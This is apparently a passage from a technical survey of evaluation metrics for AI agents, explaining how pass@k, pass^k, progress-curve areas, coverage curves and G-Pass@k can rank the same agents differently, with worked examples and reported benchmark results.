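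| Scaled area (Akke and colleagues) | Best result so far | Ten rounds of experiments | Does not arise |

### Combining several trials

With repeated trials, an evaluator can average the areas, take the largest, or measure the area under a new curve of the best progress across trials at each moment. These methods give different results. Suppose an agent attempts a task twice, with a limit of ten turns per trial. In the first trial, it reaches 0.6 in turn 1 and gets stuck, for an area of 0.57. In the second, it gains 0.1 per turn and finishes in turn 10, for an area of 0.50.

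| Method | Area |
|---|---|
| Mean of the two areas | 0.535 |
| Larger of the two areas | 0.57 |
| Best progress at each turn, trials run side by side | 0.65 |
| Best progress so far, first trial followed by second | 0.625 |
| Best progress so far, second trial followed by first | 0.75 |

The mean area across trials is what a user can expect from a single trial. It equals the area under the average curve, so an evaluator can average the curves first and get the same result.

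Chong and colleagues report the largest area for each task, averaged over tasks:

MaxAUC@k = (1/M) Σ_i max_l AUC_il

Here AUC_il is the area for trial l of task i, and M is the number of tasks. When there are more than k trials, the estimator for the expected best of k also works with areas in place of final progress. In the example, the trial that never finished the task has the largest area, so MaxAUC@k does not necessarily describe the trial with the most progress.

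MaxPPT@k likewise takes the largest PPT from the k trials, which strengthens PPT's preference for quick partial results. Suppose an agent finishes a task in four turns in 19 of 20 trials. In the other trial, it does half of the task in turn 1 and gets stuck. Its MaxPPT@20 is 0.5, which comes from the only failed trial. Maximum progress, MaxAUC@k and MaxPPT@k can each come from a different trial, so three high scores do not mean that any one trial made complete, early and efficient progress.

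The best-so-far curves combine trials. Running the two trials side by side gives 0.65, more than either trial alone, because the user switches from the first to the second when the second moves ahead in turn 7. This uses up to 20 turns in a 10-turn period. If the trials run one after the other, the budget is 20 turns and the result depends on their order. An evaluator who wants to describe a user making repeated attempts should average over the possible orders.

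### Variation in AUC as a measure of consistency

Areas can also show how much an agent's behaviour varies between trials. Two trials that both succeed count as identical for pass^k, even if one takes three turns and the other takes fourteen. Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, trained small models to behave more consistently and measured the effect with the *coefficient of variation* (CV) of AUC over eight trials of each task:

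CV = standard deviation / mean

A lower CV means less variation relative to the average. The standard deviation is divided by the mean because a standard deviation of 0.1 is large for an agent that averages 0.2 but small for one that averages 0.9.

The coefficient of variation (CV) can also change just because performance changes. On one task, training lowered a model's mean progress from 0.375 to 0.125 and its standard deviation from 0.518 to 0.354. These numbers are consistent with a fall from three successes in eight trials to one, with no progress in the other trials. Although the results became less spread out, their CV rose from 1.38 to 2.83. The table also includes a model with seven successes.

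| Successes in 8 trials | Mean | Standard deviation | CV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.354 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.518 | 1.38 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.354 | 2.83 |

When every score is 0 or 1, the CV depends only on the number of successes. A model that succeeds in seven of eight trials and a model that succeeds in one of eight are equally predictable and have the same standard deviation, but the second model's CV is seven times higher. AUC can take other values, but its CV behaves similarly on tasks where most trials either finish quickly or make little progress. A fall in CV is clearer evidence of greater consistency if the standard deviation also falls.

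Abichandani and colleagues kept only the tasks on which every model in the comparison had a mean AUC above zero, because the CV is undefined when the mean is zero. They also intended this restriction to prevent a model that always gives the same useless response from looking consistent, which it does. It also ensures that all the models are judged on the same tasks. But the weakest model then determines which tasks count, and adding a weaker one could change the CVs of all the others. The remaining tasks are also likely to be easier than the full set.

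The effect can be large in a small experiment. Abichandani and colleagues used eight test tasks from each benchmark and applied a similar restriction to pass^3. On ToolSandbox, one untrained model had a pass@1 of 14.1% and a pass^3 of 20.0%. This would be impossible if both metrics covered the same tasks, because an agent cannot succeed three times in a row more often than it succeeds once. The numbers fit if pass@1 covers all eight tasks and pass^3 covers only five, one of which the model solved in every trial. If the CV of AUC covers the same five tasks, it leaves out three of the eight, including tasks on which at least one model made no progress in any of its eight trials.

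## Why the metrics can rank agents differently

An agent's results can vary from task to task, from trial to trial, and over the turns of a single trial, and each metric summarizes this variation differently. Two metrics can therefore rank the same agents differently even if the evaluator knows every success probability exactly, so running more trials will not always make the rankings match.

### Even and uneven success across tasks

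Three new hypothetical agents are tested on the same benchmark. Agent A solves each task with probability 0.5. Agent B always solves half of the tasks and never solves the others. Agent C always solves 60% of the tasks and never solves the others. *Beyond Pass@k* uses agents like A and B to show what pass@k leaves out.

| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean success | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
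| pass@2 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| pass@4 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| pass^2 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| pass^4 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

Agents A and B have the same mean success, but a second attempt raises agent A's chance of solving each task and never helps agent B, which always repeats its first result. Agent C beats agent A when each task gets one attempt. With two attempts, agent A solves 75% of the tasks at least once and overtakes agent C. Agent C leads on pass^k for every k.

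None of these rankings is a mistake, because the metrics suit different uses of an agent.

### The effect of spread

The reversal comes from the shapes of the two formulas. For one task, the second derivative of pass@k with respect to p is

−k(k − 1)(1 − p)^(k − 2)

This is never positive, so pass@k is *concave*: its curve bends downwards, and an increase in p is worth most when p is low. With k = 4, raising p from 0 to 0.1 adds 0.34 to pass@4, but raising it from 0.9 to 1 adds only 0.0001. The second derivative of pass^k is

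k(k − 1)p^(k − 2)

This second derivative is never negative, so pass^k is *convex* and the gains are reversed. The first increase adds 0.0001 to pass^4, and the last adds 0.34.

At equal mean success, more spread in p across tasks lowers pass@k and raises pass^k. Suppose an agent has the same p on two tasks, and a change to the agent raises p on one and lowers it on the other by the same amount, leaving mean success unchanged. Pass@k falls overall because it drops more on the harder task than it rises on the easier one. Pass^k rises overall because it increases more on the easier task than it drops on the harder one. Enough changes of this kind would turn agent A into agent B.

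For k = 2, the size of the effect is the variance, as it was for batches of trials. If p has mean m and variance v across the tasks, then

pass@2 = 1 − (1 − m)² − v

pass^2 = m² + v

Agent A has v = 0 and agent B has v = 0.25, which accounts for the whole difference between them in the table.

When k is greater than 2, the mean and variance of p don't determine how agents rank. Suppose one agent never solves 20% of the tasks and has p = 0.625 on the rest, while another always solves 20% and has p = 0.375 on the rest. For both agents, p has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.0625. But the second agent has a higher pass@3 (80% against 76%) and a higher pass^3 (24% against 20%). The general rule doesn't apply here, because no series of equal and opposite changes to p would turn one agent into the other.

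The gap between pass@k and pass^k is the chance that k attempts at a task include at least one success and at least one failure. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that this chance is also concave in p, so for a fixed mean, variation in p across tasks can lower its average but not raise it. With four attempts, the chance is 87.5% for agent A and zero for agent B.

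Statisticians explain this trade-off with the law of total variance, which Milletarì and Kundu use in their framework. When every result is 0 or 1, the variance of one trial of a randomly chosen task is m(1 − m), and it divides into two parts:

m(1 − m) = v + average of p(1 − p)

Here v is the variation between tasks, and the average of p(1 − p) is the variation between trials of the same task. For a given mean, their sum is fixed, so an agent with more of one has less of the other. All of agent A's variation is between trials, so another attempt at a task it failed can succeed, while all of agent B's is between tasks, so another attempt doesn't help.

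### What a high pass^k can mean

Agent B's pass^4 is eight times agent A's, although both succeed equally often. In one sense, agent B is more reliable. If an airline can tell in advance which requests agent B handles, it can send the others to its staff and never have a failure. It can't do this with agent A, which may fail on any request.

If the airline can't tell in advance which requests agent B can handle, the agent fails half of the airline's customers, and it fails the same ones each time they call back. Its pass^4 is 0.50 because half of the tasks are easy for it and the rest are impossible, so the score is not evidence that it handles difficult requests well.

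The choice of tasks can produce such a split without any change in the agent. Suppose agent A solves each of a benchmark's 100 tasks half the time, and the evaluator adds 50 tasks that it always solves and 50 that it never solves. Mean success stays at 50%, but pass^4 rises from 6% to 28% and pass@4 falls from 94% to 72%. The ratio of pass^k to mean success therefore depends partly on the tasks, so comparing it between benchmarks is a poor way to compare agents.

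### Coverage curves

Drawing Cover@τ, the share of tasks on which p is at least τ, for every threshold from 0 to 1 gives a coverage curve, which shows the whole spread at once:

G(τ) = (1/M) Σ_i [p_i ≥ τ]

Agent A's curve stays at 1 up to τ = 0.5 and then drops to 0. Above τ = 0, agent B's curve is flat at 0.5 and agent C's is flat at 0.6.

*Beyond Pass@k* proves that pass@k is a weighted average of this curve. For a single task, the derivative of 1 − (1 − p)^k is k(1 − p)^(k − 1), and the function is zero at p = 0. Integrating the derivative from 0 to p therefore recovers the function:

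1 − (1 − p)^k = ∫₀ᵖ k(1 − τ)^(k − 1) dτ

The integral includes exactly those thresholds that the task meets. Averaging over tasks turns the share of tasks that meet each threshold into G(τ):

pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)^(k − 1) G(τ) dτ

The same steps work for p^k, whose derivative is kp^(k − 1), and for p itself, whose derivative is 1:

pass^k = ∫₀¹ kτ^(k − 1) G(τ) dτ

mean success = ∫₀¹ G(τ) dτ

Mean success is the area under the curve, so it gives every threshold equal weight. Pass@k puts most of its weight on low thresholds, and pass^k puts most of its weight on high ones. For all three metrics, the weights add up to 1.

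| Metric | Weight on τ below 0.2 | Weight on τ from 0.2 to 0.8 | Weight on τ above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@10 | 89.3% | 10.7% | 0.0% |
| pass@4 | 59.0% | 40.8% | 0.2% |
| Mean success | 20.0% | 60.0% | 20.0% |
| pass^4 | 0.2% | 40.8% | 59.0% |
| pass^10 | 0.0% | 10.7% | 89.3% |

Pass@10 mostly counts the tasks that an agent solves at least occasionally. It is nearly the same whether the agent solves them 30% or 90% of the time. Pass^10 mostly counts the tasks that the agent almost always solves, so raising the success rate on a task from 10% to 60% barely affects it.

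### When the rankings must agree

None of these weights is negative, so if one agent's coverage curve is at least as high as another's at every threshold, its mean success, pass@k and pass^k are also at least as high for every k. *Beyond Pass@k* proves this for pass@k, and the same argument covers pass^k. Agent C's curve is above agent B's everywhere, so none of these metrics can rank agent B above agent C.

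If two of the metrics rank two agents differently, the agents' curves must cross. The curves for agents A and C cross at τ = 0.5, with agent A covering more tasks at lower thresholds and agent C covering more at higher ones.

The number of times the curves cross also limits how often the agents' ranking can change as k grows. Raising k by one multiplies the pass@k weight at each threshold by a factor proportional to 1 − τ, which shifts weight towards low thresholds. If the curves cross once, this shift always favours the agent that is ahead at low thresholds, so that agent keeps the pass@k lead once it has taken it. Agent A overtakes agent C at k = 2 and stays ahead for every larger k. Researchers have seen similar overtaking when comparing models before and after reinforcement learning.

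Two agents' curves can cross without changing how the agents rank. Suppose one agent solves a benchmark's three tasks with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 1.0, and another solves them with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. At τ = 0.45 the second agent covers two tasks and the first covers only one, so the curves cross. The first agent still leads on mean success, and on pass@k and pass^k for every k, because its higher probabilities on the first and third tasks outweigh its lower probability on the second.

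To measure how far each agent is ahead, *Beyond Pass@k* adds up the area where one curve is above the other. Agent A has an excess area of 0.2 over agent C, and agent C has 0.3 over agent A. The difference between these areas, 0.1, is the difference in mean success. Reporting both areas is more informative because it shows that there is a trade-off between the agents. Areas of 0 and 0.1 would give the same difference, but one agent would be better throughout. The paper also gives each model a single score by averaging its excess area over all the other models. That score is harder to interpret because adding or removing a model can change the other models' scores.

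Drawing the curve accurately takes many trials, because the evaluator has to estimate p from the observed success rate c/n. With five trials per task, agent A would succeed four or five times on about 19% of the tasks, although its true coverage at τ = 0.8 is zero. The observed curve therefore exaggerates the spread, as the plug-in estimates of pass@k and pass^k do, and it can show crossings that do not exist.

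### Rankings that depend on which tasks an agent solves

A coverage curve doesn't record which tasks an agent solves. Two agents that each always solve half of a benchmark's tasks and never solve the rest have the same curve, even if they solve opposite halves. They tie on every pass@k and pass^k, but an airline that mostly handles flight changes would prefer the agent that solves the flight-change tasks.

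Some ranking methods do use this information. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to rate chess players and sports teams, estimates each competitor's strength from head-to-head results. To apply it to a benchmark, an evaluator counts a win whenever one model solves a task that another fails. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues, 2026) constructs an eight-question example in which this method and mean success rank models differently.

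| | 2 questions | 3 questions | 3 questions | Total solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | Fails | Solves | Solves | 6 |
| Model 1 | Solves | Fails | Solves | 5 |
| Model 2 | Solves | Fails | Fails | 2 |

Bradley–Terry ranks model 1 first, even though model 0 solves the most questions and beats model 1 head to head, by three questions to two. This is because the method counts losses to a weak opponent heavily against a model. Model 0 loses on two questions to model 2, the weakest of the three, while model 1 never loses to it.

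If each model repeated its own results in every trial, model 0's coverage curve would be flat at 0.75 and model 1's at 0.625. Mean success, pass@k and pass^k would all rank model 0 first. A higher coverage curve therefore guarantees agreement only among metrics that score each agent separately. Hariri and colleagues prove that repeating the example indefinitely preserves both rankings, so more data would not make the methods agree.

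### Requiring most attempts to succeed

Pass@k requires at least one success in k attempts, and pass^k requires all k to succeed. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?*, introduced G-Pass@k to cover the cases in between. The evaluator chooses what share of the k attempts must succeed, multiplies it by k and rounds up to a whole number, r. G-Pass@k is the chance of getting at least r successes in k attempts, averaged over tasks. The table shows it for the three agents with k = 4.

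| Successes required in 4 attempts | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (pass@4) | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 4 (pass^4) | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

Agent A leads if two successes are enough, and agent C leads if the user needs three.

With c successes in n trials, the estimate for one task counts the subsets of k trials that contain at least r successes:

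Σ_{j=r}^{k} C(c, j) · C(n − c, k − j) / C(n, k)

For the flight change with three successes in five trials, seven of the ten subsets of three trials contain at least two successes. The estimate for at least two successes in three attempts is therefore 0.7, compared with 1.0 for pass@3 and 0.1 for pass^3. The formula is correct on average for any n of at least k, for the same reason as the pass@k estimator, and more trials make it less noisy. Liu and colleagues instead describe it as an approximation that improves when n is much larger than k.

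G-Pass@k is also a weighted average of the coverage curve. Its weight at threshold τ is

k · C(k − 1, r − 1) · τ^(r − 1) · (1 − τ)^(k − r)

Setting r = 1 gives the weight for pass@k, and r = k gives the weight for pass^k. The average threshold under these weights is r/(k + 1), so requiring three successes in four attempts centres the metric on tasks with p around 0.6. As k grows with the required share of successes fixed, the weight narrows around that share, and G-Pass@k approaches the height of the coverage curve there. An agent whose coverage curve is higher everywhere therefore cannot score lower on any version of G-Pass@k.

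Liu and colleagues also combine the stricter versions into one number, mG-Pass@k, which is twice the area under G-Pass@k as the required share of successes goes from one half to 1. With k = 4, it is the average of the rows for three and four successes: 0.19 for agent A, 0.50 for agent B and 0.60 for agent C. Hariri and colleagues give an equivalent formula, 2/k times the expected number of successes beyond half of the attempts. Two successes in four attempts therefore score zero, the same as no successes. An agent that goes from never solving a task to solving it a third of the time could raise its score very little.

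Changing the share of attempts that must succeed can also change the ranking of real models. On the paper's competition mathematics problems, with k = 16, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 44.1% and Mistral Large scored 39.4% when half of the attempts had to succeed. When all 16 had to succeed, Mistral Large ranked higher, with 32.9% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 26.6%.

### Variation and timing within one task

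Measuring partial progress reveals differences between agents that success rates don't. Suppose three agents, called Steady, Volatile and Fast, each attempt one task four times with a limit of ten turns.

In every trial, Steady's progress rises at an even rate to a final value of 0.7 by turn 10. Volatile's progress also rises at an even rate until turn 10, but it finishes at 1.0 in half of its trials and at 0.2 in the other half. Fast reaches 0.65 in turn 1 and makes no further progress. The AUCs in the table start at turn 0 and use straight lines between turns.

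| | Steady | Volatile | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean progress | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Expected maximum progress at k = 4 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Expected lowest progress in 4 trials | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| Mean AUC | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.62 |
| Expected MaxAUC@4 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.62 |

Each agent ranks first on one of the main metrics. Steady has the highest mean progress, Volatile has the highest maximum progress, and Fast has the largest mean area under the curve.

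Volatile gains from repetition because at least one of its four trials reaches 1.0 with probability 15/16. The expected maximum is therefore

(15/16) × 1.0 + (1/16) × 0.2 = 0.95

Volatile would rank last with one trial, at 0.60, but its expected maximum rises to 0.80 at k = 2, so it overtakes Steady there, as agent A overtook agent C. Steady and Fast gain nothing from more trials because their final progress is the same in every trial.

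When each trial is scored only as a success or failure, the mean score determines the total variation in scores, but this is not true of progress scores. Two agents can have the same mean progress on every task and differ only in how much their scores vary between trials. The more variable agent then usually has the higher maximum and the lower minimum.

Fast has the higher AUC because it makes its progress earlier. Each gain in progress is weighted by the turn in which it occurs, as solved tasks are in the area that *TIDE* uses. With ten turns, a gain in turn 1 is multiplied by 0.95 and a gain in turn 10 by only 0.05. Fast makes its whole gain of 0.65 in turn 1, for an area of 0.65 × 0.95 = 0.62. Steady gains 0.07 in each of the ten turns at an average weight of 0.5, for an area of 10 × 0.07 × 0.5 = 0.35.

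*TIDE* uses these weights to prove that moving a gain from a later turn to an earlier one always increases the area but leaves the final success rate unchanged. A faster agent can therefore easily have a larger area than one with slightly higher final progress.

### Moving the pass mark

To compute success rates from these trials, an evaluator has to decide how much progress counts as a pass. The table gives pass@4 and pass^4 for three such thresholds.

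| Pass mark | Metric | Steady | Volatile | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | pass@4 | 0 | 0.94 | 0 |
| 1.0 | pass^4 | 0 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 0.7 | pass@4 | 1 | 0.94 | 0 |
| 0.7 | pass^4 | 1 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 0.65 | pass@4 | 1 | 0.94 | 1 |
| 0.65 | pass^4 | 1 | 0.06 | 1 |

With a pass mark of 1.0, Volatile leads on both metrics because it is the only agent that ever finishes. It has the highest pass^4 even though its trials are the least consistent. Steady and Fast behave the same way in every trial but always fall short. Pass^k measures consistent success, so an agent with perfectly repeatable results can still score zero.

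Lowering the pass mark to 0.65 puts Volatile last on both metrics for the same trials. Volatile's scores stay the same because none of its trials end between 0.65 and 1.0, while the other two agents go from failing every trial to passing every trial.

With a threshold of 0.7, Steady passes and Fast fails, although their scores differ by only 0.05, or one subgoal on a task with 20 equally weighted subgoals.

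### What would guarantee agreement on progress and AUC

For final progress, the coverage curve has a close relative. Let S(g) be the chance that one trial of a task reaches a progress of at least g. The expected mean and maximum are both areas:

mean progress = ∫₀¹ S(g) dg

maximum progress at k = ∫₀¹ [1 − (1 − S(g))^k] dg

If one agent's S(g) is at least as high as another's at every level g on every task, then its two areas, thresholded pass@k and thresholded pass^k are all at least as large, for any pass mark and any k. Statisticians call this condition *stochastic dominance*.

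Steady always gets further than Fast, so no metric based only on final progress can rank Fast higher, although a pass mark of 1.0 or 0.65 makes them tie. Metrics can disagree about Steady and Volatile because Steady is more likely to reach any level from just above 0.2 up to 0.7, while Volatile is more likely to reach any level above 0.7. The maximum progress over k trials gives more weight to Volatile's rare high scores as k rises.

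An agent can do worse than another on some tasks and still be guaranteed a benchmark average at least as high. For each pass mark, a coverage curve shows the share of tasks on which an agent reaches that mark with probability at least τ. If one agent's curve never falls below the other's for any pass mark, its thresholded pass@k is at least as high at every mark. Its maximum progress, which is the average of those scores over all marks, is therefore at least as high too.

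If one agent's average progress is at least as high as another's after every turn, its mean AUC is at least as large. Chong and colleagues give this rule for single progress curves, but it also works for average curves. The agent's mean final progress is then also at least as high, because the condition includes the last turn.

Steady's average curve is above Volatile's from the first turn to the last, so Steady has the larger mean AUC for any budget. Fast's curve is above Steady's for more than nine turns, but they cross during turn 10 and Steady finishes slightly higher. If both agents kept their final progress after turn 10, the budget would have to be at least 64 turns for Steady to have a larger mean AUC than Fast.

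An agent can have a higher average curve than another but a lower MaxAUC@k. Steady is ahead of Volatile on average at every turn, but Volatile's best trials have larger areas, so its expected MaxAUC@4 is 0.48, compared with 0.35 for Steady. To guarantee an expected MaxAUC@k at least as high as another agent's, an agent must be at least as likely to reach any given area on each task. This is the same condition as for maximum progress, with areas in place of final scores.

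If, on every task and after every turn, one agent's slowest trial is at least as far along as another agent's best trial, then the first agent cannot score lower on mean or maximum progress, mean AUC, MaxAUC@k, or pass@k and pass^k with any pass mark. It can still score lower on progress per turn, because an agent that goes on to finish a task can average less progress per turn than one that gets stuck early.

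## Ranking changes observed in experiments

The previous section used invented agents, designed to make the metrics produce different rankings. Real agents' rankings also change with the metric, but less often. In the results below, switching from an average to another metric reverses the order of about 5% to 22% of pairs of agents. Reversals are more common among the leading agents, whose averages tend to be close together.

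Some reported ranking changes come from changes in the test setup rather than the metric. If evaluators calculate two metrics from the same trials, any difference in ranking comes from the metrics. But if they also change the temperature, the scaffold or the simulated user, they have to run new trials, in which the agents may do better or worse.

### Similar means, different reliability

The clearest example comes from the Thinkingbox benchmark. Li and colleagues ran 18 agents 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. Every agent had the same tools, instructions and simulated user. A trial succeeded only if it left the company's records exactly as the task required. On 30 of the tasks, the agent's final message also had to meet a requirement, such as keeping certain information confidential.

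The table shows the six agents with the highest mean success. Here and below, the tables name each agent by its language model.

| Model | Mean success | Tasks solved in all 20 trials | Tasks solved in some trials | Tasks never solved | pass@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 | 79.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 | 91.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 82 | 358 | 67 | 86.8% |
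| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.2% | 102 | 347 | 58 | 88.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 | 71.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 | 93.9% |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 are less than one percentage point apart on mean success, but GPT-6 Astra solved 231 tasks in every trial and 147 in none, while Kimi-K3 solved 68 in every trial and 31 in none. The main difference is that Kimi-K3 had about three times as many tasks with mixed results. On those tasks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 50% of trials and Kimi-K3 in 55%.

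GPT-6 Astra, like agent B in the previous section, suits a company that knows in advance which requests the agent handles well, while Kimi-K3 suits one that can check results and safely retry.

Among the 18 agents, Kimi-K3 ranks sixth on mean success, seventh on tasks solved every time and first on pass@20. GPT-6 Astra ranks fifth, second and eleventh on the same three measures. Claude Opus 5 ranks first on mean success and tasks solved every time, but ninth on pass@20 because it never solved 106 of the tasks.

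These rankings use the number of tasks solved in all 20 trials because the published pass^20 scores appear to mix two estimators. Claude Opus 5's score of 47.53% is exactly 241 out of 507, while the other agents' scores, including Qwen3.8-27B's, look like plug-in estimates. The choice of estimator alone reverses the order of two pairs of agents. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 70 tasks in all 20 trials, two more than Kimi-K3, but its published pass^20 is lower (15.5% against 17.6%). Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5.1 also change places.

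### Errors and settings that affect perfect records

Requiring 20 successes out of 20 makes a ranking sensitive to rare faults in the testing equipment. Li and colleagues counted server errors and other technical problems as failures. In a sample of 9,157 conversations that they audited for another purpose, 63 (0.7%) had a technical error. If every trial had this chance of an error, an agent that could always solve a task would have a perfect record on it only 87% of the time, though its pass@20 would hardly change. The agents ran on different servers, so some may have lost more perfect records to these errors than others.

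Sampling settings could also matter, especially for Claude Opus 4.6, which had perfect records on 70 tasks despite a mean success of 32.1%. Li and colleagues also tested eight of their models on HumanEval+, which adds tests to HumanEval's 164 programming problems. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote exactly the same program in all five attempts on 122 problems, while the OpenAI models did this on at most 16. The researchers could not verify Claude Opus 4.6's sampling settings. If its business trials also had unusually little randomness, some of its perfect records may reflect the settings rather than the model.

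The mean success rate for Claude Opus 4.6 is uncertain too. The paper's failure rates for the five business areas imply a mean of 37.9%, not 32.1%. At 37.9%, Claude Opus 4.6 would move ahead of three other agents on this metric.

The simulated user is another possible cause. Li and colleagues used the same model, GPT-5.4-mini, for every agent, but it behaved better with some than with others. Two language models checked its replies for important claims that neither the task nor the conversation supported. They flagged 1.7% of its replies to Claude Opus 5, 10.4% to GPT-5.4 and 23.9% to GPT-5.2. Human reviewers confirmed only about half of a sample of these flags, so the true rates are probably lower. Still, a simulated user that invents an order number in one trial can cause an agent's only failure, and this may have happened to some agents more than to others.

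### A gain in mean success that disappears in pass@20

Li and colleagues also trained one of the models, Qwen3.8-27B, by reinforcement learning on 187 tasks outside the benchmark, rewarding trials that passed the same kind of checks. Mean success rose from 51.7% to 60.8%, which moved the agent from seventh place to fourth.

Milletarì and Kundu also found that the trained version did better on average in all five business areas, with gains from 3.9 points in retail to 14.5 points in banking support. Its observed success rate rose on 291 tasks, fell on 126 and stayed the same on 90. But the difference between the versions was no longer statistically significant at pass@5, and it had almost vanished at pass@20. They suggest that training mainly made the model more dependable on tasks it could already solve some of the time.

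The trained version has higher mean success than the original and roughly ties it on pass@20, so the two do not switch ranks. The trained version probably does switch ranks with Kimi-K3, because it has higher mean success but its pass@20 should be close to the original's 89.4%, which is below Kimi-K3's 93.9%. The training tasks came from the same test environment as the benchmark, so the trained agent might not rank as high in other environments.

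### Coding agents

Rankings can also change on short programming problems, where agents have much less chance to go wrong. The eight models that Li and colleagues tested on HumanEval+ had mean success rates between 90.7% and 95.2%. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 770 of 820 attempts, five more than GPT-5.6 Sol. But GPT-5.6 Sol solved more problems in all five attempts (152, compared with 145), because GPT-5.4's failures were spread over more problems.

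When both models had a tool for running Python, GPT-5.4 again had the higher mean success and GPT-5.6 Sol again had perfect records on more problems, but Sol's lead shrank from seven problems to one.

Bjarnason and colleagues tested three models on longer coding tasks, each with two scaffolds and two temperature settings, making 12 configurations. They ran each configuration ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, producing 60,000 trajectories. The models date from 2025, and current ones are much stronger.

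Two configurations had nearly equal means but quite different pass@5 scores. With the R2E-Gym scaffold, Devstral-2 at temperature 0 had a mean success rate of 35.4%, and DeepSWE-preview at temperature 1.0 had 34.4%. With five attempts, Devstral-2 reached 60.3% and DeepSWE-preview 52.9%, so Devstral-2's lead grew from one percentage point to more than seven. Reporting only the means would hide how much more Devstral-2 gains from retries.

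The paper's main comparison shows no reversal. Devstral-2 with the other scaffold, nano-agent, was ahead of DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym on all three metrics.

| | Mean success | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |

DeepSWE-preview gains more from retries (18.5 points against 12.7), but it starts too far behind to catch up.

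Agents can also swap ranks when each is run only once, because scores from single runs can differ by several points. At their recommended temperatures with R2E-Gym, Devstral-2 averaged 34.9% and DeepSWE-preview 34.4%, each with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If the scores follow a normal distribution, one run of each would rank DeepSWE-preview higher about 41% of the time.

The study also contains a much larger reversal, caused by temperature. The table shows the mean success of Qwen3-32B and DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B further trained for coding.

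| Scaffold | Temperature | DeepSWE-preview | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2E-Gym | Recommended (1.0 and 0.6) | 34.4% | 23.9% |
| R2E-Gym | 0 | 19.2% | 22.3% |
| nano-agent | Recommended (1.0 and 0.6) | 31.4% | 16.4% |
| nano-agent | 0 | 20.4% | 16.4% |

With R2E-Gym, DeepSWE-preview leads by 10.5 points at the recommended temperatures and trails by 3.1 points at temperature 0. With nano-agent, it leads at both temperature settings. The metric is the same throughout, so the reversal comes from a change in the agents' performance. The extra training may help only at higher temperatures, so the temperature 0 results don't show that it made the model worse.

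The choice of scaffold matters even more for Devstral-2. At its recommended temperature, its mean success is 63.5% with nano-agent and 34.9% with R2E-Gym. Different limits on tool calls, 500 with nano-agent and 100 with R2E-Gym, may explain part of the difference. Devstral-2 leads DeepSWE-preview by 32 points with nano-agent and by half a point with R2E-Gym. No change of metric in the study has an effect that large.

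### Average scores and pass marks

Ye and colleagues ran 14 models on Claw-Eval, three times on each of 199 tasks involving office software and conversations. They also used 101 tasks with videos, documents and web pages, on which they ran only the nine models that can process images. A trial passes if its score is above 0.75.

On the first set, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest average score, 81.4% compared with 80.4% for Claude Opus 4.6. But Claude Opus 4.6 passed 140 tasks in all three trials, five more than Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked fourth on average score and tied for first on pass@3.

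On the second set, Gemini 3 Flash had a higher average score than Gemini 3.1 Pro (50.4% against 45.7%), but Gemini 3.1 Pro passed more tasks at least once (40 against 38) and more tasks every time (16 against 15). Gemini 3 Flash seems to have done more partial work that fell short of the pass mark. The pass counts differ by only one or two tasks, so this reversal is weak evidence about which model finishes tasks more often.

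Pass@3 and pass^3 can also rank agents differently. On the 161 office tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a higher pass@3 than GLM-5-Turbo (80.8% against 73.9%) but a slightly lower pass^3 (55.9% against 57.1%). Ye and colleagues then made some of the agents' tool calls fail or respond slowly at random. As they raised the share of affected calls from zero to 60%, Gemini 3.1 Pro's performance fell by nearly twice as much as GLM-5-Turbo's, so GLM-5-Turbo's lead in pass^3 probably widened.

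The faults lowered Claude Opus 4.6's pass@3 by about 4 points, from 81% to 77%, and its pass^3 by 14 points, from 71% to 57%. The agent could usually get around the faults at least once in three attempts, but it was less likely to do so every time. A ranking by pass^3 therefore depends more on how reliable the tools are during testing.

### Progress and speed

Chong and colleagues compared six models on progress metrics. The newest, GPT-5, came out in August 2025, so the results are more informative about the metrics than about current agents. The table shows the results for 37 tasks from ToolSandbox, with eight trials per task and a simulated user who gives clear, expert instructions.

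| Model | Mean progress | Maximum progress | MaxAUC | MaxPPT | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Mistral Large | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5 | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
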